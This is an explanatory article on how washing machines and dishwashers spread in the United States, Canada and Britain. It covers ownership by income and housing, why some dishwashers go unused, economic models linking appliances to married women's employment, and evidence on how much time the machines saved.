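American ownership figures suggest that having to stand over the machine did little to slow the washer's spread. In 1947, when most manufacturers had only just begun to sell automatics, 61 percent of urban families already had a washer. By 1980 the share among all households was still only 74 percent. Most of the households that would ever own a washer seem to have bought one before automatics were common. Scott describes the 1950s as the washer's take-off, but the kind of machine people bought probably changed more than the number of homes that had one.

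Even a jump in ownership would not prove that automatics caused it, because incomes also rose in the 1950s, credit became easier to get, and many families moved into new houses with space and plumbing for a washer. A count of wringers and automatics in American homes would help. According to IPUMS, the 1960 and 1970 censuses recorded the type of washer, but by 1960 the switch to automatics was well under way.

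Canada provides a better test. The same American firms sold automatics there, mostly through Canadian branch factories, but Canadians had about two-thirds of American incomes in the late 1940s and paid more for appliances. Until 1953, credit rules also required washer buyers to pay a third of the price at once and the rest within a year. In 1959 Canadians bought three wringer washers for every automatic, the reverse of the American ratio, and automatics did not outsell wringers until 1966. Parr gives the share of Canadian homes with each type, and the last column adds them together:

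| Year | Wringer washer (%) | Automatic washer (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 73.9 | 12.1 | 86.0 |
| 1962 | 70.1 | 16.5 | 86.6 |
| 1964 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 86.6 |
| 1966 | 59.4 | 25.6 | 85.0 |
| 1968 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 83.6 |

Unless many homes had both a wringer and an automatic, total washer ownership in Canada had already levelled off by 1960, when about six in seven washers were wringers. The share of homes with an automatic then nearly tripled, but total ownership did not rise. Canadian ownership reached about today's American level with a machine that someone had to stand over.

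They had wanted those machines badly. In late 1944, 83 percent of Canadian women who had recently set up house said they had tried and failed to buy a washer. Parr estimates that by the end of 1945, unmet demand equaled more than seven years of production at the best prewar rate. One woman who got a wringer washer in 1947, after writing an anguished letter to a department store, called it "the love of my life". Like most buyers, she was probably comparing it with a washboard.

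Money and plumbing explain much of Canada's delay in switching to automatics. But in 1964, when 86 percent of Canadian homes had hot running water and the price gap had narrowed, Canadians still bought more wringer washers (203,000) than automatics (163,000). Three-quarters of the wringers went to households earning more than $5,000 a year. Three-quarters were bought to replace another wringer, so those buyers knew how much of their time the machine took.

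Parr argues that many women preferred the wringer washer as a tool. They could see how much water they were using and wash several loads in the same suds, whereas an automatic drained its water after each load. Wringers were also sturdy and easy to repair, and some came with a twelve-year guarantee. A woman in London, Ontario, wrote to a magazine in 1955 that she was appalled by how much water the new machines used at a time when Canadian towns ran short every summer. The sales figures do not depend on Parr's evidence about motives, which comes partly from 23 women who answered newspaper appeals decades later and so shows what some users thought, but not how common those views were.

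Britain followed a similar path. Many British households bought a twin-tub, which had a washtub and a spin dryer side by side, so someone had to move the wet clothes from one to the other. In 1969, when probably more than half of British homes had a washer, only 5 percent had an automatic.

Evidence from Canada and Britain suggests that the work of tending a wringer washer did not limit how many households would eventually own one. That work mattered most to people with a good alternative, whether a laundry, a low-paid laundress or, for Americans in the 1950s, an automatic washer they could afford.

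### Coin laundries and privacy

Coin laundries also let people without the money or space for a washer use an automatic and pay by the load. Scott counts these laundries as part of the washer's victory over the power laundry, since customers did their own washing. Customers had to carry their clothes there and back and often wait while the machine ran, but they no longer had to feed a wringer.

Families in New England's city apartments could use automatics without finding room for one at home. When the number of British launderettes peaked, still only about 40 percent of homes had an automatic.

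Scott says the automatic's overwhelming advantage over the commercial laundry was privacy, because strangers no longer saw or handled a family's dirty clothes. Salesmen used people's dislike of sending their laundry out. Many women did not want their clothes washed with other people's, even though the high temperatures in power laundries killed bacteria better than home washing did. Coin laundries offered less privacy than a washer at home, but customers handled their own clothes.

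Privacy helps explain why families eventually stopped using power laundries, but not why they took so long. A wringer washer at home kept dirty clothes away from strangers as well as an automatic did, yet millions of families who could have bought a wringer washer in the 1920s still sent their washing out.

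## Why did dishwashers spread slowly, and why do many go unused?

Until the Second World War, dishwashers were too expensive for most families, and they needed electricity and piped hot water, which many homes lacked. They still spread slowly after the war, probably because washing dishes by hand was bearable and the machines tended to come with new houses. Today about one owner in five doesn't run the dishwasher in a typical week. The work of loading and unloading doesn't explain this well, since even people who rinse every plate first probably spend about half as long on a load as they would washing it by hand.

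### From hotel kitchens to new houses

The US Patent Office granted more than 60 dishwasher patents between 1863 and 1888. Josephine Cochrane received her first in 1886, set up a factory near Chicago and toured the Midwest demonstrating her machine. According to Works in Progress, she had meant it for women running households, but her main customers were hotels and restaurants. At the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, two exhibition halls displayed Cochrane's machines, and the fairground's restaurants used them.

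Price was one reason families didn't buy dishwashers. Cochrane's machine cost $350 in 1911, or about $12,000 in today's money, while the average electric washing machine sold for $143 in 1925. Hotels could spread the cost over many plates. Families had fewer to wash and could make do with a 50-cent drainer like Christine Frederick's.

The machine also needed utilities that most homes didn't have. At first the user poured in hot water and worked the pump by hand. By 1894 an engine could drive Cochrane's dishwasher, and by 1903 it took hot water straight from a pipe. But at the turn of the century, fewer than 10 percent of American homes had electricity, and even fewer had both electricity and piped hot water.

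A lack of electricity or piped water can't explain why dishwashers spread slowly after 1950. Almost every home had electricity by the 1960s, but only about 7 percent had a dishwasher in 1960. Automatic washing machines also needed electricity and piped water, and Americans bought them in large numbers in the 1950s.

Gizmodo's *We're Still Waiting On The Dishwasher Utopia* puts dishwashers in about 4 percent of American households in 1958, 18 percent in 1971 and more than half in 1997. EIA's survey confirms the 1997 figure but began too late to check the earlier ones. The table that pauluk copied gives 27 percent for 1971, so it is partly unclear how slowly dishwashers spread.

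Both 1971 figures are open to doubt. The 92 percent that pauluk gives for washing machines was almost certainly too high, so the dishwasher figure may be too. Gizmodo's 71 percent for washers fits much better with the 74 percent that EIA found in 1980. However, Gizmodo's 1971 figure for refrigerators is only 83 percent, and by 1980 fewer than one household in 200 lacked one. Its source may have left out appliances that belonged to landlords, which would lower the dishwasher figure too. The true share was probably between 18 and 27 percent.

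Dishwasher ownership grew quickly in the 1970s, then stalled in the early 1980s. New houses probably drove much of the growth. A built-in dishwasher needs a cabinet-sized space, a water supply and a drain, which are easiest to provide when a builder is fitting a new kitchen. That would help explain why dishwashers are still much more common in new homes than in old ones.

Regional figures give this explanation some support. In the four federal surveys from 1980 to 1984, 40 to 53 percent of homes in the Mountain states had a dishwasher, compared with 27 to 29 percent around the Great Lakes, though washing machines were about equally common in the two regions. The Mountain states grew much faster, from 4 million households in 1980 to 7 million in 2001, so more of their kitchens were new. In 2001, dishwashers were also more common in the group of Southern states that includes Alabama and Mississippi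 (51 percent) than in richer New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania (44 percent).

But new construction can't fully explain the spread of dishwashers. Dishwasher ownership around the Great Lakes rose 18 percentage points between 1980 and 2001, slightly more than in the Mountain states, though the number of households there grew by only about a tenth.

Many families also seem to have been content to wash dishes by hand. According to Gizmodo, magazines of the late 1950s were much more likely to carry advertisements for dish soaps gentle on the hands than for dishwashers. That is only an impression, and the advertising could reflect the price of the machines as much as what people wanted.

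### Who doesn't run the dishwasher

About a fifth of dishwasher owners don't use the machine, a share that has barely changed as more homes have acquired one. In 2015, 80.1 million homes had a dishwasher and 15.9 million of them, or 20 percent, didn't use it in a typical week, according to *Dishwashers often go unused, survey finds*, a newspaper report in The Day on the federal energy survey. *Dishwashers, Clothes Washers, and Behavioral Impacts*, Jagger's 2024 conference paper on saving energy and water, reports that 73 percent of homes had a dishwasher in 2020 and that 19 percent of those dishwashers, or 17.1 million, went unused. In 2024, EIA counted 19.2 million homes with an unused dishwasher, again 19 percent of owners.

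These figures are self-reported. The 2024 survey was a web and mail questionnaire with 16,676 respondents, according to CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026). In EIA's *2024 RECS Household Questionnaire*, people who say their home has a dishwasher see the question "About how many times is your dishwasher used per week?" They enter a whole number, or 0 if they don't use it.

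A household that runs its dishwasher every other week therefore has to choose between entering 0 and 1. Some of the 19.2 million probably use the machine occasionally, perhaps after a holiday dinner. EIA doesn't ask people who enter 0 why they don't use the dishwasher, or whether it works.

The table below shows who the non-users are. It draws on EIA's breakdown by income and its *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026) and *Appliances in U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026). The last column gives the share of homes with a dishwasher that reported using it zero times a week.

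| Households in 2024 | Have a dishwasher (%) | Of those, don't run it in a typical week (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 19 |
| Income under $15,000 | 38 | 43 |
| $15,000 to $29,999 | 53 | 36 |
| $30,000 to $59,999 | 67 | 27 |
| $60,000 to $99,999 | 81 | 20 |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 91 | 12 |
| $200,000 or more | 96 | 6 |
| Homeowners | 82 | 15 |
| Renters | 61 | 31 |
| Home under 1,000 square feet | 53 | 32 |
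| Home of 3,000 square feet or more | 93 | 9 |

Low-income households are less likely to have a dishwasher and, if they have one, much less likely to run it. If every income group ran its dishwashers as regularly as households with incomes of $200,000 or more, about 6 million would go unused instead of 19 million. Non-use falls steeply as income rises, but this is hard to see from average incomes. Jagger describes non-users' incomes in 2020 as only slightly lower than users', with an average of about $50,000 compared with $58,000 to $62,000.

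Renters with dishwashers are about twice as likely as homeowners to leave them unused. Among renters, non-use was 32 percent in apartments and 29 percent in houses and mobile homes. Among homeowners, it was about 15 percent in both. So something about renting, or about the people who rent, matters more than the type of building.

### Loading and unloading against washing by hand

People still do five of the seven steps when they use a dishwasher, and owners often add another by rinsing the plates first. In one survey that Jagger cites, 55 percent of respondents rinsed first. If these steps took nearly as long as washing by hand, many owners would have little reason to use the machine.

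Jagger says only that loading and unloading a dishwasher "can be five times faster" than washing by hand. This is probably a favorable figure, since the paper encourages people to use their dishwashers. In 1912, Frederick timed herself washing 80 pieces by hand, which is roughly a full load. After she improved her method, scraping, washing, drying and putting them away took 30 minutes. At a fifth of that, loading and unloading a dishwasher could take 6 minutes.

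The time spent pre-rinsing has to be estimated from water use. Jagger quotes an old US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figure of 20 gallons, presumably for each load. A standard kitchen faucet runs at 2.2 gallons a minute, so using that much water would take about 9 minutes with the tap fully open.

Larger households run their dishwashers more often. In 2020, households that ran the dishwasher once a week averaged 1.9 people, and those that ran it at least seven times a week averaged 3.3. The example below therefore uses a couple with one load a week and a larger family with one load a day.

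| Minutes a week | Couple, one load | Larger family, seven loads |
|---|---|---|
| Washing by hand | 30 | 210 |
| Loading and unloading | 6 | 42 |
| Pre-rinsing, loading and unloading | 15 | 105 |
| Saved without pre-rinsing | 24 | 168 |
| Saved with pre-rinsing | 15 | 105 |

The larger family saves between about an hour and three-quarters and nearly three hours a week, while the couple saves only two to three and a half minutes a day. Two-thirds of U.S. homes, or 87.6 million, have one or two people (EIA, *Electronics in U.S. homes, by number of household persons, 2024*, 2026). A dishwasher would save many of these households little time, which may be one reason some never bought one.

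These numbers are rough, since a modern cook may have fewer pots than Frederick did, and a couple may well dirty more than one load a week. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If loading and unloading took 12 minutes instead of 6, a couple who pre-rinsed would still save 9 minutes a week. Pre-rinsing would have to take 24 minutes a load to cancel the saving.

Small time savings don't seem to be the main reason people leave their dishwashers unused, because the average non-using household isn't especially small. Jagger found that households with an unused dishwasher had 2.3 people on average, more than those that ran it once a week and the same as those that ran it two or three times. A typical non-using household would save 30 to 72 minutes a week by running two or three loads. Even with that average, non-users could still include many people living alone and some large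 families.

A dishwasher leaves every owner with the same five steps, but the share of owners who don't use theirs ranges from 6 to 43 percent across income groups. Washers and dryers also leave five steps, yet only 1 or 2 percent of owners don't run them.

Still, people may dislike the remaining steps for reasons besides the time they take. Someone who washes up by hand after dinner is then done, but a dishwasher owner has to load the machine, wait until it is full, run it and come back later to empty it. A person living alone may wait several days for a full load, and may need the same pan again before then. Jagger lists wanting to finish the job immediately among possible reasons for washing by hand, but gives no figure for how common it is.

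### Habit, distrust, long cycles and broken machines

Running costs are a poor explanation for why some low-income households don't use their dishwashers, since running one probably costs no more in water and energy than washing by hand. A group of California utilities concluded from several studies that washing by hand takes 190 percent more energy and 650 percent more water. The US Department of Energy's 2024 analysis used more cautious figures of equal energy use and 200 percent more water by hand. Both methods also require buying soap or detergent.

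People's beliefs about the costs may matter more. In a 2013 study that Jagger cites, only 54 percent of dishwasher owners thought the machine used less energy and water than washing by hand, and only 43 percent thought it cleaned better. But distrust alone can't determine who uses a dishwasher. Four out of five American owners run theirs, so some evidently do so without thinking it cleans better than they would.

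Long cycles don't seem to bother most users. The default cycle often takes more than two hours, and 87 percent of recently shipped dishwashers offer one that takes a little over an hour. Yet in 2024 only 2.7 million of the 80.3 million homes that ran a dishwasher used the quick cycle most of the time. The machine runs unattended, so a long cycle is little inconvenience if the household has enough plates to last until it ends. Long cycles may bother non-users more, but EIA didn't ask them.

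Habit is harder to test. California's appliance survey found that 22 percent of dishwasher owners didn't use the machine. Non-users were more likely to speak Spanish or an Asian language as their main language, and had less schooling. Jagger points out that many immigrants grew up without dishwashers, and that some families use theirs as drying racks. Such habits could plausibly lead people to wash by hand even when it takes longer. But the paper reports language, schooling and ethnicity separately and doesn't adjust for income or renting. A low-income immigrant family in a rented apartment might wash by hand out of habit or because the dishwasher leaks, and these figures don't show which.

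Renting raises the same difficulty. Tenants often move into homes that already have a dishwasher, so some have one they would never have bought. They also depend on the landlord for repairs, and Jagger notes that some are reluctant to ask. Either would help explain why non-use is twice as common among renters, but so might their lower incomes. EIA's published tables don't break down non-use by income and renting together.

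Age alone can't explain all the unused dishwashers. Jagger assumes that the unused ones are the oldest, which makes sense because people have little reason to replace a machine they don't use. But in 2024 only 11.7 million American dishwashers were at least 15 years old. Even if all of those went unused, so did at least 7.5 million newer ones. Some of the newer ones must be broken too, and asking households whether their dishwasher works would show how many.

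## How much did price, plumbing and household income decide?

Price and income do much to explain which families bought a machine first, and why British families got washers decades after American ones. Electricity and piped water mattered in the United States until about 1950 but have mattered very little since. Housing still matters. In 2024, 98 percent of American households that owned the house they lived in had a washer, compared with 53 percent of those renting an apartment. Economists disagree more about whether cheaper appliances brought married women into paid work.

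### A simple rule for buying

A machine is worth buying if the time it saves in a year is worth more than the machine costs in a year:

hours saved per year × value of time > yearly cost

The value of time is what a household would pay to escape an hour of the chore. The yearly cost spreads the price over the machine's life and adds interest and running costs:

yearly cost = P/L + rP/2 + m

P is the price, L is the machine's life in years, r is the interest rate and m is the extra spending on electricity and repairs. Interest applies to half the price because the family owes about half on average over the machine's life.

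The average washer sold for $70 in the United States in 1939. The federal minimum wage that year was 30 cents an hour, according to *Household Technology* (Cardia, 2008), an economics paper on appliances and women's work, so the washer's price equaled 233 hours of minimum-wage pay. If the washer lasted ten years, the family borrowed at 6 percent and running it cost $3 a year, the yearly cost was $7.00 for the machine, $2.10 in interest and $3.00 to run it, or $12.10 in total. If the family valued the housewife's time at 30 cents an hour, the washer had to save her 40 hours a year, about 47 minutes a week, to cover that cost. At 10 cents an hour, it had to save her 2 hours 20 minutes a week.

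Either way, nearly every family that scrubbed its clothes by hand should have bought one, and the cheapest washers cost less than half as much ($29.95 in 1936). Yet about half of American homes had no washer in 1940, and many of those had no electricity. Some families couldn't come up with $70 or a steady weekly installment, even if a washer would have been worth the money over ten years. An hour saved also brought in no cash unless the housewife could get paid work, so a husband who controlled the money might have valued it at much less than 30 cents.

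Families who sent their washing out could save the laundry bill by buying a washer, but they took on hours of work. A family that paid a laundry $1 a week would have saved about $40 a year after the cost of the machine. If the family valued its time at 30 cents an hour, that saving justified up to two and a half hours of extra work a week. At 60 cents, it justified only an hour and a quarter, which is how long five fifteen-minute loads took in a wringer washer before any rinsing. A higher income therefore made the washer easier to afford but the time spent using it more valuable, which is consistent with the weak link between income and washer ownership in American cities in 1935–36.

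The rule also ignores the option of waiting for a lower price. A family that buys this year gets a year's extra use of the machine but gives up a year's interest and the coming price cut. If the price falls by a fraction g each year, buying now makes sense when

value of this year's saved hours − m > rP + gP

Greenwood and colleagues report that between about 1950 and 1980, washer and dishwasher prices fell 5.7 percent a year, refrigerator prices 8.1 percent, dryer prices 8.8 percent and microwave prices 12.8 percent, adjusted for quality and measured in hours of work. At the washer's rate, waiting a year would have saved about $4 on a $70 machine, so few families who wanted one had reason to wait long.

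Microwaves spread fastest, then dryers, then dishwashers, and the appliances that spread faster also had faster-falling prices. Three machines are too few to prove anything, and popular machines may get cheaper because factories make more of them. The washer can't be included because it had passed the halfway mark before these price figures begin.

### A model of the household's choice

Greenwood and colleagues built this choice into a model of the whole American economy. They wanted to know whether cheaper appliances could explain why about 5 percent of married women had paid work in 1900 and about half did in 1980. In the model, a household's output of home goods, such as meals and clean clothes, is

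n = min{d, ζh}

where d is household equipment, h is hours of housework and ζ is how productive those hours are. "Min" means the smaller of the two, so more equipment yields nothing without the hours to run it, and more hours yield nothing without the equipment.

In Greenwood and colleagues' model, the old technology needs ρη hours of housework and the new one needs η, where ρ is greater than 1. They set ρ and η using estimates that housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975, which makes ρ a little over 3. They also assumed that the new technology yields eight times as much home output, because the stock of appliances per person grew eightfold between 1925 and 1980.

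In this model, the new equipment cuts a family's housework from 58 hours a week to 18, and nearly every family buys it because of that saving. The 40 hours saved equal a full working week in the model, where a woman either works full-time or has no paid job.

In Greenwood and colleagues' model, each couple decides every five years whether the wife takes a job and whether to buy the equipment. A couple that buys pays once and keeps the equipment for life, while one that waits does 58 hours of housework a week for another five years and can then buy at a lower price. Couples know all future prices, which Greenwood and colleagues concede is "a heroic assumption". When they set prices to fall 8.3 percent a year and followed one generation of young couples, nobody bought at first, and then the richest couples bought before the rest.

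In the full simulation, married women's employment rises by 51 percentage points. Household technology alone accounts for 28 of them, and the rise in women's pay from 48 to 59 percent of men's alone accounts for 10. The other 13 points appear only when both changes happen together, because a woman with 58 hours of housework a week has little time for a job, however well it pays. Without modern appliances, raising women's pay from 45 to 65 percent of men's lifts their employment from zero to 20 percent. With appliances, the same raise lifts it from 22 to 61 percent.

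The model's prices are hard to match with shop prices. In the 1980s the average man had to work about 264 hours to buy the whole set of appliances. In the model the price falls 8.3 percent a year, so the set would have taken about 12,000 hours in 1939, or nearly seven years of full-time work. But a washer and refrigerator together actually cost about $240 in 1939, which was 800 hours' pay even at the minimum wage. Greenwood and colleagues could fairly reply that their price is for equipment as good as that of the 1980s, much of which nobody could buy in 1939, but then the model's families did not face the same choice as real families.

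Greenwood and colleagues call the early spread of appliances in their model disappointingly slow. They attribute this to the model's assumption that families buy all their appliances as a single bundle, when real families bought an iron one year and a washer five years later. The model is therefore better evidence about women's employment than about how fast any one machine spread.

### What the critics found

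The main result holds without the all-or-nothing choices. In a second version of the model, families can rent any amount of equipment and women can work any number of hours, and appliances still account for about half of the rise in employment. This version depends on how easily families can replace hours of housework with equipment as equipment gets cheaper. Greenwood and colleagues set this elasticity of substitution at about 1.5. If it were below 1, cheaper equipment would lead families to do more housework. Published estimates ranged from 1.23 to 2.45, but they came from short-run economic fluctuations, and Greenwood and colleagues caution that data on long-run trends would be better.

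Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan, in *Why Are Married Women Working So Much*, are more skeptical. In their model, better home technology changes paid hours only if families see home-made and bought goods as very close substitutes or as strong complements. Otherwise families produce more at home. They find that small falls in the pay gap can explain the rise in married women's hours after the Second World War. But Greenwood and colleagues point out that the gap barely narrowed between 1940 and 1980, while married women's employment rose a great deal. The dispute is largely about whether equipment replaces hours of housework or only makes each hour more productive. Replacement seems the better description of the automatic washer, at least.

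Other critics questioned the falling price of appliances, which Greenwood and colleagues put into their model without explaining it. Buttet's 2007 paper, also titled *Engines of Liberation*, added appliance makers with market power. The four largest makers of laundry equipment had 93 percent of that market. When appliance technology improved at the same pace as technology in the rest of the economy, Buttet's model produced slightly less than half of the fall in appliance prices and slightly more than half of the rise in married women's employment. It produced the whole rise in employment only when appliance technology improved about twice as fast, and Buttet knew of no measure covering the full century that could show whether it had.

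Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time-diary studies to modern surveys and found that housework fell by much less than 40 hours a week. If appliances saved less time, they would also have freed fewer women for full-time jobs.

A model can show only that appliances could have had this effect. To test whether they did, Cardia compared about 3,000 American counties in 1940 and 1950. Over that decade the share of homes with a modern refrigerator rose from 44 to 80 percent, and the share with a private bath or shower, which Cardia used as a sign of modern plumbing, rose from 59 to 72 percent. Outside the South, women's employment rose more in counties that gained more plumbing. Refrigerators had a similar link with women's employment only in the South, perhaps because the heat made them more useful there or because ice was harder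 to get.

Working women might have bought refrigerators with their wages, so Cardia used only the part of each county's gain in refrigerator ownership that could be predicted from other facts, such as how urban the county was in 1930 and how many homes had radios. But urban counties also had more office jobs, which could also explain the result. Refrigerators are also a weak stand-in for washers because they replaced iceboxes and daily deliveries rather than hours of scrubbing.

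The best evidence on washers comes from household records, such as the 1960 and 1970 censuses used in *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation* (Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, 2010). According to a University of Notre Dame press article on the study, *Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership*, the share of married women in work rose from 33 to 43 percent over the decade, and the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent. To avoid counting appliances that women bought because they had jobs, Coen-Pirani and colleagues predicted each wife's ownership from that of single women in the same state, whose employment hardly changed. They attribute about 40 percent of the rise in married women's employment to appliances. The true share could be lower, because states where more single women owned washers may also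 have had newer housing or better jobs for wives.

Electricity may also have changed women's work outside the home. Vidart argues in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that it created more jobs for skilled women, and estimates that this explains a quarter of the rise in women's employment between 1880 and 1940. For most of that period, few homes had automatic washers, dryers or dishwashers.

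### Wires and pipes

An electric washer needs electricity, and an automatic one also needs piped water. According to Cardia, the share of American homes with electricity rose from 8 percent in 1890 to 94 percent in 1950, while the share with running water rose from 24 percent to 83 percent. In 1940, 83 percent had electric light and 74 percent had running water, so between 57 and 74 percent had both.

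Cardia says that the need for running water held back the washer, but it can't have been the only obstacle. In 1940, 61 percent of homes with electricity, or about half of all homes, had a washer. That leaves at least 6 percent of homes, and possibly more than 20 percent, that had electricity and running water but no washer. Some washer owners also carried their water, since a wringer washer didn't need a pipe. The gap between running water and washers was wider in France, where running water reached 54 percent of dwellings by 1954 but only 19 percent of homes had a washer in 1959.

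Plumbing did affect when the machines spread. During the 1940s refrigerators, which need only a socket, spread much faster than bathrooms, which need building work and often a public water supply. By 1950 a household in a rural county was more likely to have a modern refrigerator than a bath. Only 43 percent of dwellings in the less urban counties, and 52 percent in the South, had a bath or shower. Automatic washers and dishwashers went on sale in large numbers just as these homes were getting plumbing.

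### Tax, credit and wives' earnings in Britain

British families faced higher prices than Americans, partly because their governments taxed appliances to discourage people from buying them. This purchase tax, charged on wholesale prices, was meant to hold down spending and so protect the pound's fixed exchange rate. According to Scott and Pavlisa, the rate for washing machines was about 66 percent in 1951, 50 percent from 1953 and 60 percent from late 1955. The government halved it to 30 percent in April 1958 and cut it to 25 percent a year later. The tax on a washer with a wholesale price of £40 therefore fell from £24 in March 1958 to £10 in May 1959.

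Credit controls also made washers harder to buy by requiring a deposit, often half the price. In 1959 a semi-automatic washer cost about £120, or nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker, and an automatic about £174. Even the cheaper machine could therefore take four and a half weeks' wages up front. The buying rule doesn't account for this deposit, so a family could expect a washer to pay for itself several times over and still be unable to buy one.

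The government changed tax or credit rules 18 times between June 1951 and September 1965, and sales swung sharply each time. This is good evidence that the rules affected when people bought, but weaker evidence of how many went without, since a family that put off a purchase one year could make it the next. Scott and Pavlisa don't estimate how many more homes would have had a washer under lower taxes. They do show that manufacturers' pre-tax prices barely fell, after inflation, between 1954 and 1973, so most of the improvement in what families could afford must have come from lower taxes, easier credit and higher earnings.

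Scott and Pavlisa also used a 1953 survey of about 2,100 income units to see who owned a washer:

| Housing | Share with a washer, 1953 (%) |
|---|---|
| Own outright | 23 |
| Own with a mortgage | 24 |
| Council housing or rent-free | 8 |
| Rent privately | 8 |
| All, including people living in someone else's household | 10 |

Homeowners earned more than renters, but that explains only part of the gap in washer ownership. When Scott and Pavlisa held income and region constant, homeowners were still the most likely to have a washer, at around 15 percent. Those with a mortgage were as likely to have one as those who owned outright, though they usually had less wealth. Scott and Pavlisa think that homeowners' newer houses and larger kitchens helped, as did the wish to look respectable. Income also had a strong effect of its own. Only 10 percent of families had a washer, and a family with 10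 percent more income was 0.7 percentage points more likely to own one.

The source of the income may have mattered too. An extra pound from the wife raised the estimated chance of owning a washer about twice as much as one from her husband, but by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent, the gap is smaller than its margin of error and could be chance. Scott and Pavlisa attribute the gap to wives earning their income in time they would otherwise have spent on housework, which gave their families more need of the machine.

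Another explanation is that a wife with her own earnings had more say over what the family bought. Scott and Pavlisa tested this on the 1953 data and found no evidence for it, but their estimate was imprecise. A wife who earned as much as her husband could have been anywhere from about 6 percentage points less likely to 6 points more likely to own a washer than a wife who earned nothing. A much stronger later test, on 28,111 households with working wives between 1969 and 1981, also found that the ratio of the wife's earnings to the husband's had no positive effect.

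In the later data, an extra £1 in the wife's hourly pay went with a 2.8 to 4.4 point higher chance of owning a washer, but longer working hours did not go with a higher chance. This is close to what the buying rule implies, since her hourly pay is the survey's best measure of the value of her time. But these are comparisons between families, and a washer may also have helped some women take better jobs.

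British ownership of labor-saving appliances grew faster in the 1970s, and Scott and Pavlisa credit lower sales taxes and equal pay laws, which the government phased in between 1970 and 1975. The share of married women with earnings rose from 44 percent in 1968 to 58 percent in 1980. The tax explanation fits the middle of the decade less well. Value added tax replaced purchase tax in April 1973 at 10 percent, but from November 1974 to April 1976 the rate on most appliances was 25 percent of the retail price. This was a heavier tax than in 1972, when buyers paid 25 percent of the wholesale price.

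Higher earnings didn't make washer ownership equal. Over the 1970s the gap between the highest-income households and those below the median shrank only from about 27 percentage points to 24. One reason is that launderettes gave people without much money or space another way to wash clothes. In 1980, 19 percent of private renters had used a laundry or launderette in the previous two weeks, compared with 7 to 8 percent of other households.

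### Income and housing in the United States today

American households with higher incomes are still more likely to own a washer, though washers have been on sale for a century. In 2024, according to EIA, 57 percent of households with incomes under $15,000 had one. The share was 74 percent for those with $15,000 to $29,999, 83 percent for the next group up, and 96 percent for those with $200,000 or more. Dryer ownership was within about 4 points of washer ownership in every group. Dishwasher ownership rose more steeply with income, from 38 percent in the lowest group to 96 percent in the highest.

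Part of that income gap is really a housing gap, because many low-income households rent apartments. EIA also breaks ownership down by tenure and type of home, with mobile homes counted as houses:

| Households in 2024 | Washer (%) | Dryer (%) | Dishwasher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own a house | 98 | 97 | 82 |
| Rent a house | 86 | 85 | 58 |
| Own an apartment | 70 | 67 | 78 |
| Rent an apartment | 53 | 50 | 62 |

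For washers and dryers, the type of building matters most. Of the 19.5 million homes without a washer, 14.2 million are rented apartments. If renters lived in houses as often as owners do, and the share of renters with a washer stayed the same within each type of building, about 84 percent of renters would have a washer instead of 63 percent. That would close nearly two-thirds of the gap between renters and owners. Many apartment buildings have a shared laundry room, so a private washer saves their residents only the trip downstairs and the wait for a free machine.

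Renting has a large effect on whether a home has a dishwasher, while the type of building has little. A homeowner who does the dishes weighs the price of a dishwasher against the time it would save them. In a rented home, the landlord pays for the machine and the tenant saves the time. The landlord gains only if the dishwasher raises the rent or helps the home let faster, and so may not install one even when it would easily be worth its price to the tenant.

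## How much time did the machines save?

Electric machines and running water cut the time one American farm wife spent on a load of laundry by 71 percent in the 1940s. Weekly housework fell by much less, because families washed more clothes and housewives took over work that servants and laundries had done. The best modern evidence on washers comes from a lottery in Bogotá, Colombia, where mothers in families that won a washing machine spent about 2.5 fewer hours a week on laundry than mothers in families that lost. There is much less evidence on dryers and dishwashers.

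### One farm wife, before and after

In 1945 and 1946 the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that helped bring power lines to American farms, supervised a study of 12 farm wives. It compared how long they took to do laundry by hand and with electrical equipment, and the women wore pedometers to measure how far they walked. Greenwood and colleagues take the results from *Electrical Merchandising*, which described one of the women, Mrs. Verett, in detail. The study timed her doing 38 pounds of laundry before and after she had an electric washer, dryer and iron.

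| Mrs. Verett's laundry | Before | After | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing (minutes) | 240 | 41 | −83 |
| Ironing (minutes) | 270 | 105 | −61 |
| Total (minutes) | 510 | 146 | −71 |
| Ironing as a share of the total (%) | 53 | 72 | – |
| Distance walked (feet) | 6,303 | 665 | −89 |

Her laundry time fell from eight and a half hours to just under two and a half, and she walked about a tenth of a mile instead of more than a mile. The equipment cut washing time by a larger share than ironing time, so ironing became nearly three-quarters of the remaining work. An electric iron stayed hot without a stove, but she still had to push it over every piece.

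The 41 minutes probably include only the time she was working. A Bendix automatic of the period held nine pounds, so 38 pounds would have taken at least five loads, and no household washer and dryer could have finished them in 41 minutes.

These figures come from one woman's laundry, and a magazine for appliance dealers had reason to choose a striking case. Some of the saving also came from no longer carrying and heating water, because Mrs. Verett got a water system and a water heater along with the appliances. On the other hand, she already had a gasoline-powered washer, so the "by hand" figure understates how long hand washing took. A woman with a scrubboard would have saved more time.

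Greenwood and colleagues don't mention folding in their account. If folding 38 pounds of clothes took half an hour with or without the machines, total laundry time would have fallen by 67 percent instead of 71. They call estimates of the time appliances saved "somewhat speculative" and say that controlled studies of single tasks are hard to find.

### Did housewives work fewer hours?

In 1974 Joann Vanek published an article in *Scientific American* based on fifty years of time diaries, surveys in which people record what they do through the day. According to *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, an essay by the sociologist Daminger on the dispute that followed, Vanek found that women with jobs did less housework than earlier generations had, but women without jobs did as much as ever.

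The early diaries came largely from US Department of Agriculture surveys of homemakers. In one survey, described in the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*, women spent 51.6 hours a week on homemaking. Food took about 24 of those hours (47 percent), and clothing and textiles, including mending as well as laundry, took about 11 (22 percent).

In "Less Work For Mother?", an article in *Invention & Technology*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who also wrote *More Work for Mother*, estimates that full-time American housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week both in the early twentieth century and half a century later. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964, although washing machines had spread to most homes in between.

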